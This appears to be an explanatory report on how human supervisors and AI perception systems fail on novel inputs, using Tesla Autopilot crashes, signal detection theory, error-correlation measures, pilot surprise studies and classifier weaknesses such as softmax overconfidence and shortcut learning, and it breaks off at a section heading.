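# How humans and AI fail on novel stimuli, and what error correlation means for human oversight

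## What counts as a novel stimulus, and when are two observers' errors correlated?

Many AI systems work under a human supervisor who is responsible for noticing and correcting their errors, such as a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a scan or a driver who watches the road while the car steers itself. This supervision makes sense only if the person is often right where the system is wrong. People and learned perception systems (programs that learn to recognise objects from large collections of examples) both misclassify things they have not encountered before, though not always the same things.

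A crash in Taiwan on 1 June 2020 illustrates most of the elements of this question. At 6:35 in the morning, a delivery lorry overturned on National Highway 1 and blocked two lanes, with its roof facing the oncoming traffic. A Tesla drove straight into it nine minutes later, according to the times in Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). The Tesla's driver said that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was on. Police reached the same conclusion in a preliminary investigation, according to IBTimes, and put the car's speed at 68 miles an hour. The lorry's driver, who was standing on the road, had to jump out of the way, and nobody was hurt.

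Traffic was light and visibility very good. Fox News (2020) described camera footage in which another vehicle, presumably driven by a person, slows and goes round the lorry as the Tesla approaches. The Tesla's driver told the authorities that he saw the lorry and braked too late. Forbes' *Tesla In Taiwan Crashes Directly Into Overturned Truck, Ignores Pedestrian* (2020) concluded that he could not have been paying much attention, since the lorry was so easy to see.

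An attentive person would very probably not have made the machine's error, but the supervision still failed. Whether a human supervisor can correct an AI depends partly on whether the two make different errors, and partly on whether the supervisor looks, recognises the error and acts in time.

### Four kinds of novelty

A novel stimulus is an input unlike those that an observer, human or machine, has learned from or expects in that situation. The narrower technical term for machines is out-of-distribution (OOD), which describes an input that differs from the model's training data. People have no training set that anyone could inspect, so researchers must decide what the term means for people before applying it to them.

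Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, define novelty for people by how far their accuracy drops. They used degraded images, the kind of novelty that laboratories study most. These were photographs of ordinary objects with added noise, blur or reduced contrast, which people had sorted into sixteen categories. For each of 65 distortion conditions, they took the average human accuracy on a log-odds scale, subtracted the average for undistorted images, and divided by the spread between people on the undistorted images. The scores fell into four clusters, which they call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. The extreme cluster contained exactly the conditions in which people did no better than guessing.

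The score puts blur and noise on one scale, which distortion settings alone cannot do. But because it defines human novelty by human failure, it cannot be used as evidence that novelty makes people fail. It also tracks difficulty more than unfamiliarity. A heavily blurred dog is hard to recognise without being new, while the overturned lorry was easy to recognise even though few drivers had seen one.

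The lorry is another kind of novel stimulus, a familiar object in an unusual view. Car cameras mostly record lorries from behind or from the side, and Forbes suggested that Tesla's classifiers had been trained on few examples of overturned ones. This is an informed guess, because Tesla did not even comment on whether Autopilot was on.

An object can also be novel because it fits no category the observer knows, so its novelty depends on who is looking. In May 2021 a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned double trailer before dawn in Fontana, California, and its driver died. An expert who studied the video for the Wall Street Journal, in a film that VoiceTube transcribes, thought that the system had not trained on pictures of overturned double trailers and "just didn't know what it was". According to the same account, a person would have seen that something big was in the road. ABC7's *Fatal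 Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021) mentions a passing motorist who had already stopped to help, so at least one person apparently had seen it. People can brake for "something big" without naming it, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels has no such category unless its designers included one.

The last kind is a familiar object in an unexpected place or role, and the Taiwan crash includes an example of this too. The lorry's driver was standing in a motorway lane, trying to direct cars away from the wreck. Forbes found the car's failure to brake for him harder to explain than its failure to brake for the lorry, because vision systems are trained extensively on pedestrians. It also said that human drivers often hit pedestrians on motorways because they do not expect people there. If so, humans and machines may well fail in the same cases of this kind,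 for different reasons.

One event can be novel in several ways, and the cause of a failure may remain unsettled. Simulations of the Taiwan crash by the company Cognata suggested that the camera's exposure was too bright, which would have turned a white lorry into a featureless blob. If so, the car's problem was a degraded image after all, and the driver's eyes did not have that problem.

### Signal detection theory

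Forbes also considered the car's radar. The lorry must have sent back strong reflections, but the hedge in the middle of the road does too, and it lies straight ahead where the road curves. A car that braked for every such reflection would brake constantly. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists have used since the 1940s, describes this problem for any observer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) recommends the theory for any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimulus apart.

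Teaching notes from NYU give the example of a walker on a foggy night who hears what might be footsteps and sees what might be a figure. Under the theory, the walker's brain combines these clues into one number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. The number is usually low when the street is empty, though a gust of wind may raise it, and usually high when somebody is there, though thick fog may lower it. Plotted over many nights, the numbers form two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for noise alone and one for signal plus noise.

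Because of the overlap, no rule can be right every time. The observer answers yes when the evidence exceeds a set amount, called the criterion. If the signal is present, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. If it is absent, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms, and raising it reduces both.

What the criterion cannot change is the distance between the two curves. This is the observer's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and it comes from two observable rates:

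d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In an exercise from Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection*, an observer has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. The z-values are 1.28 and −0.52, and d′ is 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.81 before rounding. Now take a more cautious observer with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The z-values are 0.52 and −1.28, and d′ is again 1.81. The second observer misses three times as many signals as the first and is no worse at telling signal from noise. (The formula assumes bell curves of equal width, an assumption that real data may violate.)

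The right criterion depends on how common signals are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the standard rule, which is that the observer should say yes when the evidence is at least β times as likely under signal as under noise. Here β is the odds against a signal multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If one moment in a hundred contains a hazard and both mistakes are equally harmful, β is 99. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, β falls to 1.

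Different kinds of novelty can cause misses that look the same from the outside but would need different remedies. Fog, glare and blur push the two curves together and lower d′. A pedestrian on a motorway may be perfectly visible, but an observer who considers pedestrians there almost impossible will need a lot of evidence before accepting that one is present.

The theory also applies at two levels in supervised driving. The driver and the camera both detect obstacles, and the driver also detects the camera's errors. In this second task, an AI error is the signal and a needless intervention is a false alarm. Meyer and Kuchar treat a person and an automated aid as two detectors of the same event. Their joint performance depends on the sensitivity and criterion of each, and on the correlation between the information they receive.

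### Joint outcomes and error correlation

Two observers can have the same hit rate and miss entirely different items. To see whether they do, a researcher has to give both the same items and score each observer on every item.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | a: both right | b: only the human right |
| **Human wrong** | c: only the AI right | d: both wrong |

The letters stand for shares of all items and add up to 1. Human accuracy is a + b, and AI accuracy is a + c. Cell b is the share of items where a human supervisor could correct the AI's error, and cell c is the share where the supervisor could spoil a correct output. When b and c are large compared with d, the errors are complementary.

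Error correlation, φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to right-or-wrong scores:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Error correlation is zero when knowing that one observer is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is, positive when both are wrong on the same stimuli more often than expected by chance, and negative when this happens less often than expected by chance.

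Research on vision more often reports error consistency, κ (kappa), which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from a statistic for agreement between human raters. It starts from the share of items on which the observers are both right or both wrong, a + d. That figure misleads by itself, because good observers agree a great deal without having anything in common: two independent observers who are each 95% accurate match on 90.5% of items, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates. Geirhos and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and divide by the largest excess that is arithmetically possible:

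κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates.

Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80% of items. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

| | Independent errors (κ = 0) | Agreement on 84% (κ = 0.5) |
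|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only the human right | 16% | 8% |
| Only the AI right | 16% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |

Neither observer has become less accurate, but cases where both are wrong have tripled, and cases where only the AI is wrong have halved. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of out-of-distribution images, reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models, so 0.5 is high but plausible.

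In this example φ is also 0.5, because the human and the AI are equally accurate. Both measures have the numerator ad − bc. The denominator of κ is the average of two products (the human's accuracy times the AI's error rate, and the AI's accuracy times the human's error rate), while the denominator of φ is the square root of those two products multiplied together. The denominators are equal when the accuracies are equal. Otherwise κ is closer to zero than φ. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation coefficients out of their comparison, arguing that they do not measure agreement properly, which is a fair objection if the question is whether two systems behave alike. For supervision, the more natural question is whether the person is more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong, and φ measures that directly.

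*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the share of results that one observer might as well have copied from the other, when both are equally accurate. If the person above copied half of the AI's results and was independently 80% accurate on the rest, the two would agree on all of the copied half and 68% of the other half, or 84% overall.

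When two observers differ in accuracy, κ cannot reach 1. If a person is right on 95% of items and an AI is right on 70%, κ is at most 0.22 (and φ at most 0.35), even when the AI gets wrong every item the person gets wrong. A low κ may therefore reflect unequal accuracy more than errors on different items. Estimates of κ are also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2.

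φ can also be positive when two observers work in different ways. Suppose both observers always get the easy half of the items right, and each gets 60% of the hard half right, independently of the other. Both are 80% accurate overall, and φ is 0.25 only because the same items are hard for both. Xu and Dickens's group analyse mild and severe distortions separately, partly to avoid mixing easy and hard items. The cause matters less to a supervisor, since a shared error goes uncorrected whatever produced it.

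Neither φ nor κ depends on which wrong answers the observers gave. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare two equally accurate classifiers, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other bears for books. They propose misclassification agreement, which uses only the cases in cell d, where both observers are wrong, and measures how often they give the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. If the pair in the worked example chose the same wrong label on 9 of their 12 joint errors, and 3 matches were expected by chance given how often each observer uses each label, the score would be (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.67. A supervisor whose wrong answer differs from the AI's sees a disagreement and may look again, but one who made the same mistake sees the AI's answer as confirmation. When there are only two possible answers,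 such as "obstacle" and "clear road", two wrong observers always give the same answer, so the measure can't distinguish one pair of observers from another.

### Reviewing outputs and monitoring live

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Their definition covers settings that make very different demands on a supervisor, from slow decisions in medicine or the courts to fast ones in automated driving.

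A radiologist reviewing an AI-written report has a finished output to judge and has time to read the scan before looking at the AI's answer. Each case is then counted in one cell of the joint-outcome table, and φ is straightforward to compute.

Somebody monitoring a moving system has no such items to judge. The AI's mistake may be a failure to act, as when the Tesla held its lane, and at 68 miles an hour a car covers about thirty metres every second. The table can still describe what the person would have judged if they had been looking, but they may never make that judgement. In October 2026, Viviani (2026) reported in *Dashcam* on a Tesla driver in California who said he had been asleep, with the car driving itself, before it hit a highway patrol cruiser and injured two people. If he was asleep, he could not have caught the car's mistake, however independent his errors were from the car's.

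Automated vehicles have created two supervisory jobs. A safety driver sits in the vehicle, ready to take over. The Machine Record's *A Scania autonomous test vehicle touched a kerb in autonomous mode* reports 65 interventions over 6,535 kilometres of operation in a Swedish trial by the lorry maker Scania, or about one every 100 kilometres. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice from a distance. The definition from BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes driving the vehicle and any immediate safety-critical intervention from this role.

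*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports that paid services without a safety driver were running in more than 20 cities by March 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes their cars as still meeting situations for which they have no script. Guidance from AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, has the vehicle request remote help when it meets circumstances beyond its design, but an overturned lorry would not trigger that request if the vehicle had not detected it.

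## How do people fail when they meet something unexpected?

People also fail on novel stimuli when they are in control themselves rather than supervising a machine. They may mistake the stimulus for something else (misclassification), not notice it (non-detection), or recognise it too late to act (delay). Much of the evidence comes from pilots, because a flight simulator can present the same emergency to the same person with and without warning. The emergencies themselves are seldom new. For example, airline pilots learn how to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. A stall is a novel stimulus in these experiments because the pilot is expecting something else when it happens.

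### The model of startle and surprise

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its crew let the aircraft stall and failed to recover. According to Landman's (2019) doctoral thesis, the French investigators concluded that a "startle effect" played a major role. They also criticised the training of the time because its exercises were repetitive and familiar to crews.

Landman's project was first titled "Inducing startle response in flight crew", but its focus moved from startle to surprise. Startle is a fast stress reflex to a sudden, intense or threatening event such as a pistol shot. The first measurable reactions come within 10 to 20 milliseconds and include a blink and a tightening of the face and neck muscles. If the threat seems real, the stress persists and may grow. Surprise is slower. It arises when a person notices something that does not fit their expectations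 and that they cannot immediately explain. Lightning in a thunderstorm can startle a pilot who was expecting it, while a baffling action by the autopilot can surprise a pilot without startling them.

Aviation incident reports mention surprise far more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* cites an analysis of a US reporting system's records from 1994 to 2013, which found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so the people reporting them may have used the two words loosely.

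*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines earlier theories of both reactions into one model. The model begins with an ordinary cycle in which the pilot perceives something, appraises it, chooses an action, and then perceives the result. The appraisal is usually quick and automatic.

A frame guides every part of this cycle. It is a mental structure, such as a story, a map or a plan, that connects separate pieces of information and gives them meaning. People build frames from experience. A pilot whose active frame is "normal climb" knows which instruments to watch, what they should show and what to do next. This makes skilled work fast, but it also makes the pilot look for some things and filter out others.

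The pilot continually compares incoming information with what the frame predicts. A mismatch surprises the pilot only if it exceeds a threshold. The pilot may miss a faint cue because the frame makes it seem unlikely, which Landman and colleagues treat as a form of confirmation bias.

A surprised pilot has to make a conscious effort to work out what caused the mismatch. The pilot may decide that the odd reading was a misperception and keep the frame, or may add detail to the frame to account for the new information. If the information is correct and the frame is fundamentally wrong, the pilot has to replace the frame, a step known in the model as reframing. Reframing requires crossing a second threshold, because people avoid concluding that they have misunderstood the whole situation. Attention may then narrow to confirming the wrong frame, as Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2024) note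 in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. A pilot who loses one frame without finding another can only react to events one at a time.

In the model, startle affects the cycle through stress. Quickly appraising something as a threat produces stress, and discovering that one's frame is wrong may do so too. Stress does most harm to slow appraisal and reframing, because it takes up working memory, makes it harder to switch between complex tasks, and draws attention towards apparent threats and away from what matters to the plan. The quick, automatic part of the cycle suffers less, which may explain why a startled pilot can act promptly but wrongly. The narrative review mentions the pilot of Colgan Air flight 3407, who pulled back on the controls when the aircraft stalled on approach, although the correct response to a stall is to push the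 nose down.

Nobody has put numbers on the model's thresholds, and it is flexible enough to explain most accidents after the fact. It does make some testable predictions, including that a wrong frame will make people misread a legible instrument. Landman tested this with non-pilots, in a simulator and in a real aircraft. She misled them about which way the aircraft was banking and then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon, the instrument that displays the bank angle. The false expectation caused them to misclassify what they saw and steer the wrong way, even though the instrument was in view and showed the true angle. A few took a very long time to correct the first mistake.

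### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Casner, Geven and Williams tested eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release on their study, reports that all eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised, so they evidently knew the procedures. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual drills, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills leave out the step of recognising an emergency in its many forms, because the crew already knows what is coming.

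*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of expectation with tighter controls. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, were briefed on stall recovery and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, in an order that varied between pilots. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose upwards.

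In the expected condition, the experimenters told the pilots that a stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the surprise condition, they said the next part of the session was about illusions of movement, and asked the pilots to climb above the landmark and notice any odd sensations of pitch. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to rate their sickness on a scale low beside the throttles. They then used computer logs to check whether each pilot had followed four parts of the recovery procedure.

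| | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.02 seconds | 4.12 seconds |

Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, six met the same number, and none met more. The pilots were looking away from their displays when the stall began, so the doubled response time is weaker evidence of the effect of surprise than it appears. The distraction does not so easily explain why ten fewer pilots began by lowering the nose, the most important step. One pilot said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch", much as the model describes.

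The effect of surprise was limited, however, since all twenty pilots recovered without dramatic loss of height, and many failed some of the criteria even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues admit that their short practice session did not make the pilots fully proficient, and that full proficiency might protect against surprise. A study by Schroeder and colleagues, which Landman reviews, suggests that it may not. They misled airline pilots about the next event and then stalled the aircraft on final approach, and 78% of the pilots made errors in a recovery they had already carried out many times. That study had no expected stall for comparison, so some of those errors might have occurred without the surprise.

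In *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, Kinney (2018) used eye tracking at the University of Otago to study where university students and general aviation pilots looked during a simulated engine failure and stall, each in an expected and an unexpected version. The 22 pilots had between 15 and 2,050 flight hours, according to PsyPost's *Eye-tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan*.

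The two emergencies disrupted the pilots in different ways. In the unexpected engine failure, their hearts beat faster, their pupils widened, and their gaze showed attentional tunnelling, meaning that they focused on some of the available information and neglected the rest. In the unexpected stall, their eye movements suggested that they had not recognised what was happening. The first kind of error is handling a known problem badly, and the second is closer to not noticing the problem. The pilots performed worse in the unexpected events, but higher arousal was not associated with worse performance, so stress alone is a poor explanation.

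Kinney also compared students, pilots with student or private licences, and pilots with commercial licences. Arousal, information processing and performance did not differ significantly across the three groups. Expertise apparently did not help, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the earlier research that Landman reviews, some studies found that experienced pilots cope better with unfamiliar problems, while others found no benefit or even a slight disadvantage. One possible reason experience might not help is that many normal flights make a pilot's frames rigid.

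### Whether startle or surprise does the harm

Pilots need to learn to calm down if stress is the main problem, but they need practice at working out what is going on if the main problem is a wrong frame. Landman's stall experiment supports the wrong-frame explanation. On a scale from 0 to 10, pilots rated the unexpected stall about 7 points more surprising than the expected one and 3 points more startling. Their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both conditions. But startle can delay a response even when the plan doesn't need to change. Martin and colleagues had pilots fly a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with and without a fire alarm and a loud explosion. The noise did not change what the pilots had to do, but a third of them started the manoeuvre late.

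Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate startle from surprise. In their simulator, 26 professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios. Two were a normal take-off and a normal landing, and the other six contained an event such as a failed engine, a lightning strike, a blank main display, or cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and pressed a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower answers would indicate that the event had taken up some of their mental capacity. After each scenario, the pilots rated from 1 to 5 how startled and how surprised they had been.

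Each extra point of startle was associated with answers that were 49 milliseconds slower, after adjusting for differences between scenarios and between pilots. Surprise had no significant effect on speed (2 milliseconds per point), and neither reaction significantly changed how many answers were correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that startle disrupted the pilots more than surprise did.

Being startled slowed the pilots modestly, and having to deal with the problem seems to have slowed them more. Going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add about 200 milliseconds. The engine failure added 257 milliseconds over a normal take-off, even after the model accounted for both ratings. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but the average slowing was about the same as in the normal take-off. The slowing lasted for all 28 seconds of measurement in the three scenarios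 that required manual correction, but faded quickly after the lightning strike and the display failure.

The result for surprise is compatible with the stall experiment because the two experiments measured different things. A pilot with the wrong frame may be slow to recognise a stall and still sort numbers at normal speed. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their events were too easy to explain to require much reframing. Answers were slower in the more surprising of the eight scenarios, but those scenarios also tended to be more startling, and eight scenarios are too few to separate the two effects. Laboratory findings on startle also conflict. Schwartz and colleagues found that startle did not impair performance on a simple task without flying, and slightly improved it when the task was demanding.

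In this experiment, pilots with more flight hours slowed down less, with a correlation of about −0.6. The correlation with age was equally strong, and the older pilots were mostly the ones with more hours, so we can't tell from the data whether age or experience mattered. The data also concern spare capacity and provide little evidence on whether experienced pilots recognise an emergency sooner, so they don't change Kinney's doubtful result on expertise.

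### Training for surprise

Landman tested whether unpredictable practice prepares pilots for problems they have not met. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar twin-propeller light aircraft. Ten faced the failures in mixed order, under varying conditions and without a full explanation beforehand. The other ten practised the same kinds of failure in blocks, and knew in advance what would happen and how to respond.

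All twenty pilots then faced a new combination of problems. The right engine lost power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nobody had taught them how to land in those conditions. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the other group. Four in that other group lost control in the air.

The varied group named the engine failure no faster than the other group (about 22 seconds against 20), but they handled it better. As they slowed for landing, they used much less throttle, which kept the good engine from pushing the aircraft into a roll that the weakened controls could not correct. They also found the events easier to understand and less surprising. The test came soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long these benefits last. When the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a fault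 neither group had practised, the two groups did about equally well. Varied practice apparently helped the pilots understand one type of problem without making them better at handling unexpected events in general.

Pilots can't practise every possible emergency, so the aviation industry has also looked for general techniques. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on managing startle, which included a brief checklist. Landman tested a four-step version, in which the pilot consciously relaxes, calls out the basic flight readings, identifies the problem and makes a plan. Twelve pilots learned the checklist, and another twelve had the same training without it. In four startling and surprising scenarios, the checklist group planned further ahead and made more decisions before events forced them to. But the checklist seemed to hinder their first reactions, and they tended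 to begin it too early, while they still needed to attend to the aircraft.

An airline that worked with Landman taught a simpler technique during its regular training. Pilots who felt overwhelmed were to turn their head slowly from the side window, across both sets of instruments, to the other pilot. Very few used the technique in the surprising scenario that followed, and most had a low opinion of it. They had received less explanation and practice than the checklist group, so the comparison is not a fair test of the technique. Even so, both results suggest that a method for regaining composure takes time and attention when pilots have the least to spare.

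### Inattentional blindness

People can also miss a novel stimulus while calm. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is on another task. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, tested for it in experts doing their own job. They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it.

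Eye tracking showed that twelve of those twenty had looked directly at the gorilla without noticing it. None of 25 people without medical training saw the gorilla, and they were far worse than the radiologists at finding nodules. Expertise helped the radiologists much less with the unexpected object than with the nodules they were looking for.

The gorilla experiment is worrying because it suggests how completely a search task can keep radiologists from noticing other things, and real scans do contain abnormalities that nobody asked about. Missing the gorilla while counting nodules is not itself a diagnostic mistake, since a gorilla has no medical meaning. In Landman's model, the mismatch never passed the first threshold. Training in how to stay calm would not have helped, because the radiologists who missed the gorilla were never surprised and so never began the reframing that stress can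 disrupt.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Each of these failures could come from lower sensitivity (d′) or from a stricter criterion. We can rarely tell which from the experiments, because measuring d′ requires a false-alarm rate and most of them recorded only how people responded when something had gone wrong. In Drew's study, for instance, each radiologist was shown one gorilla, and nobody counted how often radiologists report strange objects that are not there. Attributing a failure to either cause is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

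Attentional tunnelling probably lowers sensitivity, because a person who neglects half of the instruments has less information for telling situations apart. Inattentional blindness may also lower sensitivity to anything the person isn't searching for, though a radiologist who dimly noticed a shape and dismissed it would have had a criterion problem. There is less evidence that stress lowers sensitivity. Chen's startled pilots answered more slowly but no less accurately, so the study found no loss of sensitivity.

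A wrong frame mainly affects the criterion. People who had been misled about the bank angle could read the artificial horizon, but they needed more evidence before accepting an answer they did not expect. We can calculate how strong this effect can be from the standard rule for setting a criterion. For a driver who has a high d′ of 3 and considers a miss and a false alarm equally harmful, the best criterion lies ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between the noise and signal curves, where β is the odds against a signal.

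If the driver thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of an obstacle, β is 99 and the criterion lies 4.60/3, or 1.53, above the midpoint. The signal curve is centred 1.5 above it, so the driver detects about 49% of obstacles at a single glance. If the driver thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, β is 9,999, the criterion moves up to 3.07, and the driver detects about 6%. The driver's eyesight and the obstacle are the same in both cases. (Most drivers would consider a miss far worse than a false alarm, which lowers both criteria but leaves the distance between them unchanged.)

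A low detection rate like this is reasonable if obstacles are that rare. It becomes a failure when the driver's estimate is wrong for the road ahead, for example because a crash has just blocked it. An accurate warning would correct the estimate, but the driver still could not see detail lost to fog or darkness.

### Late recognition by drivers

Drivers seldom have to decide at a single glance. They accumulate evidence as they keep looking. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) at the robotaxi company Waymo used this idea in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*. They objected that the usual notion of reaction time comes from experiments in which timing starts at a clear signal, which real traffic often lacks. For example, a car ahead that begins to slow down gently looks at first much like one that is keeping its speed.

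In Engström and colleagues' account, a driver holds a belief about what will happen next, for example that the car ahead will keep moving. Surprising observations that violate this belief gradually shift it until the driver has enough evidence to act. A driver should therefore respond quickly when the car ahead brakes hard, and later when it slows gradually, even if equally attentive in both cases. The team fitted a simple version of this model to real crashes and near-crashes, which a large US study had recorded with instruments in people's own cars.

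Their account explains delay without assuming startle or a fixed human reaction time. Its weakness is that the recordings show what the driver could see but not what the driver believed, so researchers have to infer from the footage when the situation should have become surprising. An evidence-based model with a badly chosen starting belief could still fit the timing of many responses.

Accumulating enough evidence to recognise an obstacle also takes longer for a driver who thinks one is less likely. In the worked example, a driver who puts the chance of an obstacle at 1 in 100 starts with odds of 99 to 1 against it, and one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 starts with odds of 9,999 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the second driver needs twice as much evidence before an obstacle seems as likely as a clear road. If evidence arrives at a steady rate and the first driver needs one second, the second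 needs two. At the speed of the Tesla in the Taiwan crash, a car travels about thirty metres in that extra second. On a real road, the image of an obstacle grows faster as the car gets nearer, which would shorten the second driver's delay, but that driver would still start braking closer to the obstacle.

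## How do learned perception systems fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Pilots and drivers failed largely because of attention, expectation and stress. Learned perception systems have other weaknesses, which come from their training and from how they turn an image into a label. Most of them are neural networks, programs whose numerical settings change during training until their outputs match the labels on a large set of examples.

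### Forced choice among known classes

A standard image classifier calculates a score for every label on its fixed list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

confidence in a label = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

Suppose a car's classifier has four labels and its camera picks up a sofa that has fallen off a van. None of the labels fits, but "lorry" scores highest because the sofa has a boxy outline.

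| Label | Score | e^score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 1 | 2.718 | 94.8% |
| Car | −3 | 0.050 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian | −3 | 0.050 | 1.7% |
| Cyclist | −3 | 0.050 | 1.7% |

Softmax uses only the gaps between the scores and discards their overall level, which might have shown that nothing on the list fitted the sofa well. A real lorry with scores of 9, 5, 5 and 5 would also get 95%, although all its scores are much higher than the sofa's. The sofa's 95% means that "lorry" fits much better than the other three labels, but it may still fit badly.

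One remedy is to add a class for inputs that fit none of the existing ones. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, with a suitable design, this extra class dominates the original ones as inputs move far from the training data. This result may not help with a picture of a sofa on a road, which is not very far from the training data because the road, the sky and the light are all familiar.

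Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. Unless the question is multiple-choice, they don't have to choose from a fixed list of answers, so they can in principle answer "a sofa" or "I can't tell".

### Shortcut features

Training favours any feature that predicts the labels, even one that has little to do with the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of cows. Grazing cows usually stand on grass, so a network can improve its training results by relying on the grass and may then misclassify a cow on a beach. According to the paper, larger datasets do not remove the problem, because they contain systematic biases too.

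For several years the best-known shortcut was texture. In an influential experiment, Geirhos and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks tended to name the object the texture came from, while people named the one with the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test was unbalanced because the texture filled the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes.

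Researchers tested image recognition by removing one kind of information at a time. With texture smoothed away, an older network, ResNet-50, kept 80% of its original accuracy. When each image was cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Two networks with more modern training kept 62% and 65%, so much of the older network's weakness came from its training. Most of the test images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

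Networks trained on medical images relied on colour, while those trained on satellite and aerial images relied on texture. A shortcut that works in one field may therefore not exist in another.

Newer models still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best often relied on them. Extra training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but it lowered their overall performance.

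### Confidence far from the training data

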